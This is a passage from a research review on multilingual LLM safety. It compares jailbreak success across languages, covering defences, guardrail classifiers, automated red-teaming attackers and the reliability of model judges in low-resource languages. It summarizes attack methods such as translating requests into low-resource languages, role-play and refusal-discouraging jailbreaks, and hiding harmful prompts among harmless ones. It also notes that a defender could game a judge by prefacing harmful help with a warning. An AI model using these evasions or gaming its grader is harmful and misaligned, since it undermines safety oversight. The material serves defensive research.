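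| Model | English | Other high-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content. An attacker who could try all nine languages succeeded even more often, getting an unsafe answer from GPT-4 in at least one language for 27.3% of the prompts.

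With an English role-play jailbreak attached, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 72.1% of the English prompts and 80.9% of the translated ones, and the amount of text available in a language no longer made much difference. When Deng and colleagues translated the jailbreak as well, the unsafe rate for translated prompts fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT understood too little of the translated jailbreak to follow it.

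They also tried a remedy called Self-Defence. ChatGPT generated 50 English examples, 30% of them unsafe requests with safe answers and the rest ordinary questions, and translated them into the nine languages. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the 500 examples cut unsafe answers to plain requests from 10.2% to 4.0%, and unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 80.9% to 60.0%. This shows that translated data helps, but because every test language was also a training language, it doesn't show that safety transfers to languages left out of training.

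As Deng and colleagues raised the share of unsafe requests in the training data, the model became safer but less accurate on general language tests. They suggest that the curt refusals in the data partly caused the drop in accuracy.

### How finished models behave in other languages

Small open models still had large gaps in 2025. Before looking for refusal directions, Wang and colleagues measured how often three models complied with 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. These are seven of the languages:

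| Model | English | French | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 12.4% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

(The paper's text gives 74.9% for Qwen in Yoruba.)

The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain these rates. There is plenty of Korean text, yet Llama complied with Korean requests about 13 times as often as French ones.

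An answer can also count as compliance without giving harmful help. Wang and colleagues translated the answers back into English and used a classifier to judge whether the model had refused. A confused Yoruba answer with no refusal could therefore count as compliance, much like the answers in Nguyen and colleagues' test that only translated the request.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages with plain requests and two jailbreaks. One jailbreak turns the request into formal logic. The other surrounds it with rules that discourage refusal, and its inventors had tuned the version used here against GPT-4o. The paper counted only answers that a judge model labelled unsafe, not invalid ones. The table shows unsafe answers to HarmBench's 200 requests, with and without the rule-based jailbreak.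 Sonnet 4 is an Anthropic model from 2025.

| Model | Request | English | German | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 6.0% | 13.5% | 15.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | 94.5% | 98.0% | 85.0% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
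| GPT-4o | Jailbreak | 15.0% | 30.5% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Sonnet 4 | Plain | 6.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4 | Jailbreak | 0.0% | 30.5% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% | 16.0% |

On plain requests, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 were about as safe in low-resource languages as in English. But the jailbreak that never worked on Sonnet 4 in English worked almost half the time in Chinese, Turkish and Swahili, a gap that tests using only plain requests could have missed. This is a bad sign for English-only self-play, which mainly teaches a defender to resist disguised requests. Resistance to a disguise in English can evidently disappear in another language, even one with as much text as Chinese.

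On Llama, by contrast, the jailbreak worked almost every time in English and German, and least often in Telugu. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow elaborate tricks better in languages they handle well, which fits Deng and colleagues' results from translating their jailbreak. Leaving out invalid answers probably also makes the models look safer in languages they write badly.

GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 are now well behind the best models, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

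Atil and colleagues also tried two defences, one of which was a prompt that gets the model to check its own answer. This prompt removed more than 90% of Sonnet 4's unsafe answers to the rule-based jailbreak in every language where there were any. It was less effective for GPT-4o in Bengali, where the share of unsafe answers fell from 82% to about 25%. With the smaller Qwen model, it raised the share of unsafe answers to plain requests in English from 11.5% to 27.5%.

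The other defence was a small classifier trained on one Qwen model's answers to plain requests. It detected unsafe answers to both jailbreaks well, with F1 scores of up to 0.87 and 0.89, but reached only 0.68 on other models' answers to plain requests. Neither defence tests whether safety training transfers across languages, because the prompt involves no training and the classifier appears to have been trained on answers in all ten languages.

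### Using English as the target

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, trained models to prefer safe answers in other languages as strongly as they already do in English. They took a request $x$ in language $t$, a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, and measured the preference by a "reward gap":

$$RG^t = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

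where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token of the safe answer was therefore $e^{1.58} \approx 4.9$ times as likely as a typical token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as likely in Swahili. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

Training minimizes $(\beta\, RG^t - RG^{\text{en}})^2$, where $RG^{\text{en}}$ is the original model's gap in English and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. With $\beta$ at 1, the Swahili loss would start at $(0.05 - 1.58)^2 \approx 2.34$. The Arabic loss, with a gap of 0.60, would start at 0.96, so training pushes the model harder in Swahili. The push stops once the gaps match, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A second term in MPO's loss keeps the model's internal activations for English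 prompts close to their original values.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 100 English examples and machine translations of them into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. Their method cut the average attack success rate across six MultiJail languages from 31.9% to 6.0%. In Swahili, the rate fell from 37.8% to 10.8%, while DPO training on the same examples left it at 37.1%.

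This is a large improvement from very little data, but all six test languages were in the training set. The main results leave out MultiJail's other four languages, which were not in the training set.

Llama's ordinary abilities hardly changed. Its average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 45.4% to 44.7%, and its non-English chat score rose slightly. These tests don't measure over-refusal, and the safety tests can't detect it either, because they count only a meaningful refusal as a successful defence.

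### A chat model tested in six unseen languages

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, did leave languages out. They trained on harmful queries in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then also tested in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. The method needs translated queries but no example answers, because one model acts as both teacher and student:

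1. The student sees a harmful query in Bengali, for example.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, sees that query, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. One of them writes a response. In the "on-policy" version it is the student, and in the "off-policy" version it is the teacher.
4. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's.

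The tokens that begin a refusal matter more than the ones that follow, so Qin and colleagues give each token a weight:

$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log K}\right)\big(1 - p_S(y_t^*)\big)$$

Here $y_t^*$ is the teacher's most likely token, $p_S(y_t^*)$ is the student's probability for that token, and $H_t$ measures the teacher's uncertainty among its $K = 32$ most likely tokens. Suppose the teacher puts nearly all its probability on "Sorry" as the first word of the reply, so that $H_t/\log K$ is 0.1, and the student gives that word a probability of 20%. The weight is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For a later word where $H_t/\log K$ is 0.5 and the student's probability is 80%, the weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

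The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on MultiJail in the six unseen languages. The last column gives accuracy on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test with four options per question.

| Training | Italian | Vietnamese | Korean | Thai | Javanese | Swahili | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 13.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% | 39.4% | 69.5% | 48.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 6.4% | 50.8% | 17.7% |
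| DPO | 2.9% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% | 41.5% |
| MPO | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 14.9% | 22.2% | 14.9% | 47.9% |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 48.2% |

Self-distillation did best overall, but even supervised fine-tuning cut attack success in Javanese from 39.4% to 6.4% without any Javanese safety data. So transfer to unseen languages doesn't require a special method, at least in this model. Achieving it without damaging the model is harder. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored below the 25% that random guessing would give on MMMLU, so it may have been refusing ordinary questions or no longer answering them properly.

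Transfer was weaker in Qwen3-8B. On-policy self-distillation reduced attack success from 14.0% to 1.9% in Italian, but only from 19.7% to 16.8% in Javanese and from 94.9% to 67.6% in Swahili. Qin and colleagues count invalid responses as successes for the attacker. The off-policy version had an attack success rate of 63.8% in Swahili, but invalid responses accounted for 57.1 points of that and unsafe ones for only 6.7, so the high rate mostly reflects the model's poor Swahili.

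Self-distillation left Llama's knowledge score unchanged and slightly improved its arithmetic, so indiscriminate refusal is unlikely. But because the training queries were harmful, a model could also learn to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, and these tests contain no such requests. A multilingual version of XSTest would be a useful check.

The method also depends on strong safeguards in English, because those are the only safeguards the teacher can pass on. Its success in Llama is consistent with the idea that a model can recognize harm in some languages without acting on that recognition.

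### Guardrails in unseen languages

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of transfer in *OMNIGUARD*, where they trained a small classifier to detect harmful prompts from the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They used the layer where sentences were most similar to their own translations, compared with unrelated sentences. They translated 2,800 English examples into 52 other natural languages and 20 ciphers, such as shifting every letter by a fixed number of places. They trained the classifier on 29 natural languages and 8 ciphers, and tested it on the remaining 24 languages and 12 ciphers.

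For comparison, they fine-tuned two existing guardrails on the same 37 training languages. PolyGuard had originally trained on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages. The version of DuoGuard was the 1-billion-parameter one that learned from the generator's saved data. Five of the seven test sets contain only harmful prompts, so it is worth separating them from the two that also contain harmless text:

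| Guardrail | Accuracy on harmful-only sets | Accuracy on mixed sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 85.8% | 72.1% | 81.9% |
| PolyGuard, fine-tuned | 75.9% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| DuoGuard, fine-tuned | 30.5% | 53.7% | 37.1% |

OmniGuard's lead comes entirely from the harmful-only sets, where a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. On the mixed sets, PolyGuard did slightly better. Verma and colleagues don't report false alarms separately, so OmniGuard may detect more harm partly because it flags more inputs overall, including harmless ones.

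Even so, OmniGuard scored only slightly lower on the unseen languages (81.9%) than on all 73 languages (84.8%). Part of the gap is probably due to ciphers, which were harder for OmniGuard and made up a larger share of the unseen languages.

However, many of the unseen languages have close relatives in the training set. The classifier was trained on Bosnian and tested on Croatian and Serbian, and it was trained on Swedish and tested on Danish and Norwegian. Averaging the results for languages such as Basque, Armenian and Amharic separately would give a harder test.

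*MrGuard* used far fewer training languages. It trained an 8-billion-parameter guardrail on about 30,000 English examples and translations of some of them into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, then added reinforcement learning on versions with local slang and references. The guardrail outputs its reasoning before its label.

Their tests also included three guardrails trained on other languages. Every prompt in MultiJail is harmful, so the share of prompts that a guardrail caught equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$. None of the four guardrails had safety training in Swahili, Italian or Korean. The shares for those languages are approximate because they come from an average of three F1 scores.

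| Guardrail | Languages in safety training | Caught in English | Caught in Swahili, Italian and Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, Russian | 97% | 93% |
| GuardReasoner | English | 91% | 64% |
| WildGuard | English | 91% | 34% |
| DuoGuard | English, French, German, Spanish | 83% | 18% |

Guardrails trained only in English worked to some extent in other languages, but how well depended heavily on the guardrail. GuardReasoner and WildGuard were similar in size and equally good in English, yet GuardReasoner caught almost twice as many harmful prompts in the unseen languages. GuardReasoner reasons before it answers, which may have helped.

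MrGuard's result is impressive, but it needs the same caution as OmniGuard's because MultiJail has no harmless prompts and so can't measure false alarms. On two other test sets that include harmless prompts, MrGuard's F1 was 91.0 and 91.5 in the training languages, and 86.9 and 92.7 in unseen ones. So MrGuard isn't flagging everything, although the tests give no separate false-alarm rate.

DuoGuard's result is the most relevant to self-play, because DuoGuard trained against a generator that adapted to it. Adding French data to its training had improved its performance in Spanish and German, but these results suggest that the benefit doesn't extend to many other languages. They don't show that adversarial training caused this limit, because DuoGuard is also far smaller than the other three models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

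The MrGuard team also combined a new attack with an unseen language by placing each harmful prompt between harmless questions in Vietnamese. DuoGuard's average F1 fell from 51.9 to 0.6 and LlamaGuard3's from 77.1 to 8.7, while MrGuard's fell only from 96.5 to 92.4. Every test prompt was harmful, so a guardrail that flagged any prompt in this format would also have scored well.

### The missing test of self-play

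A limited search found no chat model trained by self-play and then tested in languages missing from that training. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes transfer methods that change the training data, the training objective or the model's internals, but none that use self-play.

The available evidence is too mixed to predict the result with any confidence. Llama-3-8B's improvement in Javanese suggests that a defence can carry over to other languages, but Sonnet 4's failures in Chinese suggest that it may not.

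Three copies of one chat model could provide the missing evidence:

- The English copy trains by self-play in English alone.
- The multilingual copy trains by self-play in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Indonesian, with the attacker writing in all six.
- The translation copy trains on attacks saved from the English run, translated into the same six languages.

Translating the finished attacks gives the translation copy the same disguises as the English copy. If the researchers translated only the undisguised seed prompts, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the language or the disguise. All three copies should get the same number of prompts, the same proportion of harmless requests and the same amount of added fine-tuning. The training would need few resources with the code that Liu and colleagues released for Self-RedTeam.

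The researchers would then test all three copies, and the original model, in languages that none of the training used:

| | Plenty of text | Little text |
|---|---|---|
| Related to a training language | Portuguese | Javanese |
| Not closely related to any | Turkish | Yoruba |

This choice would help separate the effect of a related language from that of having more text. Native speakers should write both the harmful requests and the harmless ones that look suspicious. The harmful requests should appear both in plain form and disguised by an attacker that none of the copies has faced. The researchers should report unsafe, safe and invalid responses separately, along with over-refusal in each language.

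Researchers would need about 690 requests per language for each copy of the model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% attack success rate from a 15% one. MultiJail has 315 per language, enough to distinguish 10% from about 18%. Researchers should also repeat each training run, because two runs of the same method can produce different defenders.

If the English copy did as well as the others, developers could play the game in English and expect the benefits to carry over to other languages. If the multilingual and translation copies did equally well and both beat the English one, training in several languages would matter, but translating saved attacks would be enough. If the multilingual copy did best, that would mean an attacker writing in each language finds weaknesses that translated attacks miss. And if all three copies improved in Portuguese and Turkish but not in Javanese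 or Yoruba, the main obstacle would probably be the model's poor knowledge of those two languages, which none of these three kinds of training would fix.

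## Can attack generators and judges work in languages with little data?

To run self-play in Yoruba, developers would need an attacker that writes convincing Yoruba, a way to keep each seed prompt's label correct when the attacker rewrites the prompt, and a judge that can tell harmful Yoruba answers from harmless ones. If any of these fails, the defender trains on bad data.

### Attackers that work through translation

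Many automated attackers avoid the first problem by writing in English. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, MM-ART. A language model writes an opening message in English, and software translates it into the target language. The software then translates the reply into English, and another model uses it to write the next message. Singhania and colleagues chose this method because their attackers wrote worse when prompted in other languages.

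After five turns, attacks had succeeded in 40.9% of English conversations, averaged over six target models, compared with 44.7% in Spanish, 53.0% in German, 59.0% in Arabic, 65.8% in Hindi and 71.1% in Japanese. An attacker that writes only English can therefore find many failures in other languages. But all these languages have far more text than Yoruba, and neither the attackers nor the targets were learning.

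Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, trained an attacker to write Turkish directly. They translated English attack prompts into Turkish, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the translations, and then trained it with a GFlowNet method against a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. A guardrail classifier scored the replies during this training.

The Turkish attacks succeeded more often than English ones from a matching attacker, but they were less varied. Against a Gemma 3 model three times as large, the Turkish attacks' success rate fell by much of its value, while the English attacks' rate stayed high. Ozcam and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of variety. The translated data also carried over American subjects. For example, one sample Turkish attack is a request for a US senator's home address.

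The results also depended on the judge. When LlamaGuard3 replaced Qwen's guardrail, the Turkish attacker succeeded more often but with less varied attacks, while the English attacker succeeded less often but with more varied ones. The judge's ratings are used both to reward the attacker and to count its successes, so some of this difference may come from how the two judges grade.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that takes its goal as a plain description, such as getting a model to write malware. Another language model turns the description into examples, possible disguises and a grading guide, so training doesn't need a ready-made harm classifier. On goals kept out of training, the attacker with the best validation score succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the untrained model.

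This could help in languages that have no harm classifier, but a judge would still have to apply the grading guide to answers in Yoruba. Padmakumar and colleagues also did not train or test their attacker for languages other than English. The attacker did write some attacks in other languages, because switching language was one of the suggested disguises.

### What native speakers found in Yoruba and Pidgin

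In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) argue that automated attackers lack the idiom and cultural knowledge to write realistic attacks in such languages. The researchers wrote their own prompts and tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws heavily on English.

Of the 400 harmful English prompts, 172 were adapted from existing collections and 228 were newly written about Nigerian politics, ethnic groups and everyday situations. A Yoruba linguist corrected machine translations of all 400, and a native speaker translated them into Pidgin from scratch. Two native speakers per language then marked whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt. Each figure below comes from about 120 answers.

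| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 92% | 12% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 72% | 23% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 28% | 48% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 11% | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 87% |

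Qwen3 understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, which may be why it looks like the safest model in that language. In Pidgin, which it understood much better, 28% of its answers were harmful. GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba prompts but refused only 1% of them, compared with 47% in English.

The comprehension scores also have problems. The annotators rated GPT-4o mini as understanding only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. They may have counted some of its refusals as failures to understand. They also rated Llama-3.1-8B as giving harmful answers to more Yoruba prompts than it understood, perhaps because it sometimes repeated the prompt word for word.

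Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models that Liu and colleagues trained with Self-RedTeam. If it played both attacker and defender in Yoruba, its very limited ability in the language would hinder both writing the attacks and interpreting them.

### Whether people write better attacks

Anyanwu and colleagues base their argument about idiom on earlier work, since they didn't test an automated attacker. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, come closer to testing one. They took 55 multi-turn jailbreaks that had worked in English, translated them with Google Translate and sent them to seven models as fixed scripts. Native speakers then corrected the opening messages and continued the conversations themselves, adapting to each answer.

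| Language | Fixed script | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili (Swahili) | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But people also beat the script by 15 points in English, where nothing needed translating, and by only 12 to 13 points in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Much of their advantage probably came from adapting to the models' answers, which a trained attacker can also do. The comparison is rough because the speakers attacked only three of the seven models and varied in skill, with success rates in isiZulu ranging from 29% to 79%.

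Local knowledge seems to help expose failures, and an attacker model might not have to supply all of it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes prompt templates with slots for the names of real local groups, institutions and events. The filled-in prompts exposed failures that translated prompts did not. Native speakers could fill such slots for an attacker model that writes the language well but knows little about the place.

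### When a label doesn't survive translation

An attacker working in a new language often starts from an English seed prompt and the safety label given to the English version. *MrGuard* states the usual assumption that a prompt's safety label stays the same when the prompt is translated. To check this, it used GPT-4o-mini to label each translation again and discarded any whose new label differed from the original.

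GPT-4o-mini also wrote the translations, so this check could repeat the model's mistakes, as with DuoGuard's harmfulness ratings. The check would also discard correctly labelled prompts that GPT-4o-mini misjudged, although a guardrail may need to train on those prompts.

Translation usually preserves what the user is asking for. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a judge model rated 99.7% of translated WildJailbreak prompts as keeping their original intent. But whether a prompt should be labeled harmful can depend on local law as well as intent. A question about brewing beer at home is harmless in most countries, but where alcohol is illegal, it asks for help with a crime.

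*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem that arose when government AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages. One prompt, meant to test for copyright violations, involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The annotator for Cantonese judged it by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful.

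Some harms also depend on how well the model can use a language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The researchers left copyright requests out of their results because they tested the model's ability to write Yoruba rather than its safety.

Even rare label errors can do a lot of damage when a system trains mainly on the classifier's apparent mistakes, as DuoGuard does with its synthetic data. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 prompts, 20 of them with the wrong label, and the classifier is right on 95% of prompts. It misclassifies 49 of the 980 correctly labelled prompts. It also classifies 19 of the 20 mislabelled prompts correctly, but these count as mistakes because they don't match the labels. All 68 prompts enter the training data, and 19 of them, or 28%,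 have the wrong label.

The problem grows as the classifier improves. At 99% accuracy, it would misclassify about 10 correctly labelled prompts and disagree with nearly all 20 wrong labels, so about two-thirds of the new examples would be false. If only 0.3% of labels were wrong, as the 99.7% figure might suggest, the share of false examples would still be about 5% at the earlier accuracy and 23% at 99%.

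### How accurately judges read other languages

Researchers often translate answers into English before grading them because judges tend to work best in English. MM-ART used this approach, as did Wang and colleagues when they measured compliance in 14 languages. But the warning from Dan and colleagues about machine translation applies here too, and Atil and colleagues found in preliminary tests that grading was more accurate without translation.

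Many studies don't check their judges carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource settings and found that researchers tended to trust model judges too much and often relied on just one.

Vij and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Disagreement was 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. The amount of text in a language is thus a poor guide to how well a judge will do, although different annotators worked on different languages, and some may have been stricter than others.

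The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. The judge also missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, and it didn't recognize a Kiswahili refusal that began with "Sorry, I can't".

Incoherent answers are another problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the same answers from Llama-3-8B. Neither marked any English answers as invalid, but out of about 315 Swahili answers, GPT-4o marked 94 as invalid and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 71.

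A poor judge can also agree with people most of the time. If 10% of answers are unsafe, a judge that misses half of them and never flags a safe answer still agrees with people 95% of the time. Researchers therefore need to report both the detection rate $s$, the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of safe answers that it flags.

### What a weak judge does to self-play

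Suppose the defender earns 1 when the judge calls its answer safe and −1 when the judge calls it unsafe. An unsafe answer then earns $1-2s$ on average, and a safe one earns $1-2f$. The average advantage of answering safely is

$$(1-2f)-(1-2s) = 2(s-f)$$

With a perfect judge this advantage is 2, so an imperfect judge shrinks it by a factor of $s-f$. In this invented example, the judge is good in English and weak in Yoruba:

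| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, $s$ | 95% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate, $f$ | 2% | 20% |
| Average reward for a safe answer | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Average reward for an unsafe answer | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Factor, $s-f$ | 0.93 | 0.30 |

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's training signal shrinks as much as the defender's. In Yoruba, the judge labels half of the attacker's real successes as failures and a fifth of its failures as successes.

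Learning slows by more than the factor of three between 0.93 and 0.30, because the rewards are also noisier. The number of graded answers needed to tell safe behaviour from unsafe with a given confidence is proportional to

$$\frac{s(1-s)+f(1-f)}{(s-f)^2}$$

This is about 0.078 in English and 4.6 in Yoruba, so the players would need nearly 60 times as many graded answers in Yoruba. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as Self-RedTeam does, wouldn't fix this, because it scales up the judge's errors along with the useful signal.

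More data can average out a judge's random errors, but not its systematic ones. If the judge accepts harmful help that follows a warning, the defender can get full reward by adding a warning and then giving the harmful help. The attacker gets no reward for provoking such answers, so training doesn't push it to keep finding them.

The judge's errors also distort the results that researchers report. If the defender really fails on a share $a$ of attacks, the measured attack success rate is

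$$m = f + (s-f)\,a$$

| True attack success rate | Measured in English | Measured in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.2% | 32% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 23% |
| 0% | 2% | 20% |

Training that cut the true attack success rate in Yoruba from 40% to 10% would appear to cut it only from 32% to 23%. Even a perfect defender would appear to fail 20% of the time. Researchers who know the judge's true-positive rate $s$ and false-positive rate $f$ can calculate the true attack success rate $a$ from the measured rate $m$, using $a = (m-f)/(s-f)$, but they can't recover the training signal that the attacker and defender lost.

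### Whether stronger models will close the gap

Better multilingual models should help with all of these problems, and some evidence suggests they already do. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far behind today's best models, understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and gave few harmful answers. But Google hasn't released its weights, so outside researchers couldn't train it as an attacker the way Liu and colleagues trained theirs.

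Some judges now do well outside English. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator judged whether answers in English, Chinese and a mix of languages gave harmful help. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. It was similar across the three kinds of text. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, the older GPT-4o averaged 0.63. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o had to choose among four labels.

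Judging can also improve without a better model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* used a majority vote of three open models, which agreed with people about 94% of the time. The comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers in each language, so the judges couldn't score well by calling everything safe. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that a judge agreed with people more often on whether an answer was safe than on how to rate its harm on a five-point scale. A safe-or-unsafe reward may therefore be more reliable than a graded one in these languages.

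Even strong judges differ in how many answers they flag. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged fewer answers than GPT-4o in every lower-resource language. Without human labels, it isn't clear whether GPT-4o flagged harmless answers or Gemini missed harmful ones.

There is less evidence for Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues write that model judges can't yet replace native speakers in Yoruba or Pidgin, but they didn't test a model judge. They plan to release their human labels, which other researchers could use to test current judges.

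### How to tell whether a language is ready

Before training in a language, developers could run several hundred rounds of the game without updating either model and have native speakers check the results. The speakers would label each rewritten prompt without seeing the seed prompt's label, using a written policy that specifies which country's law and customs apply. They would then mark each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid without seeing the judge's verdict.

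This would show how many of the attacker's prompts make sense, how many labels changed, how often the defender understood the prompt, and the value of $s-f$. The developers should measure the same things in English, where self-play has already improved defenders, to see how far behind the language is. They should also let native speakers attack the same defender with the same number of tries, in case people find kinds of failure that the attacker misses.

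With 300 safe and 300 unsafe answers, the uncertainty in $s-f$ would be about 3 percentage points for the English judge in the example and 7 for the Yoruba one. The speakers should label randomly chosen answers until they have enough of each kind, because checking only the answers the judge flagged would leave out the harmful ones it missed.

Developers would need to repeat the check late in training, because by then the defender may have learned to write the kinds of harmful answers the judge accepts, and $s-f$ could be much lower than at the start.
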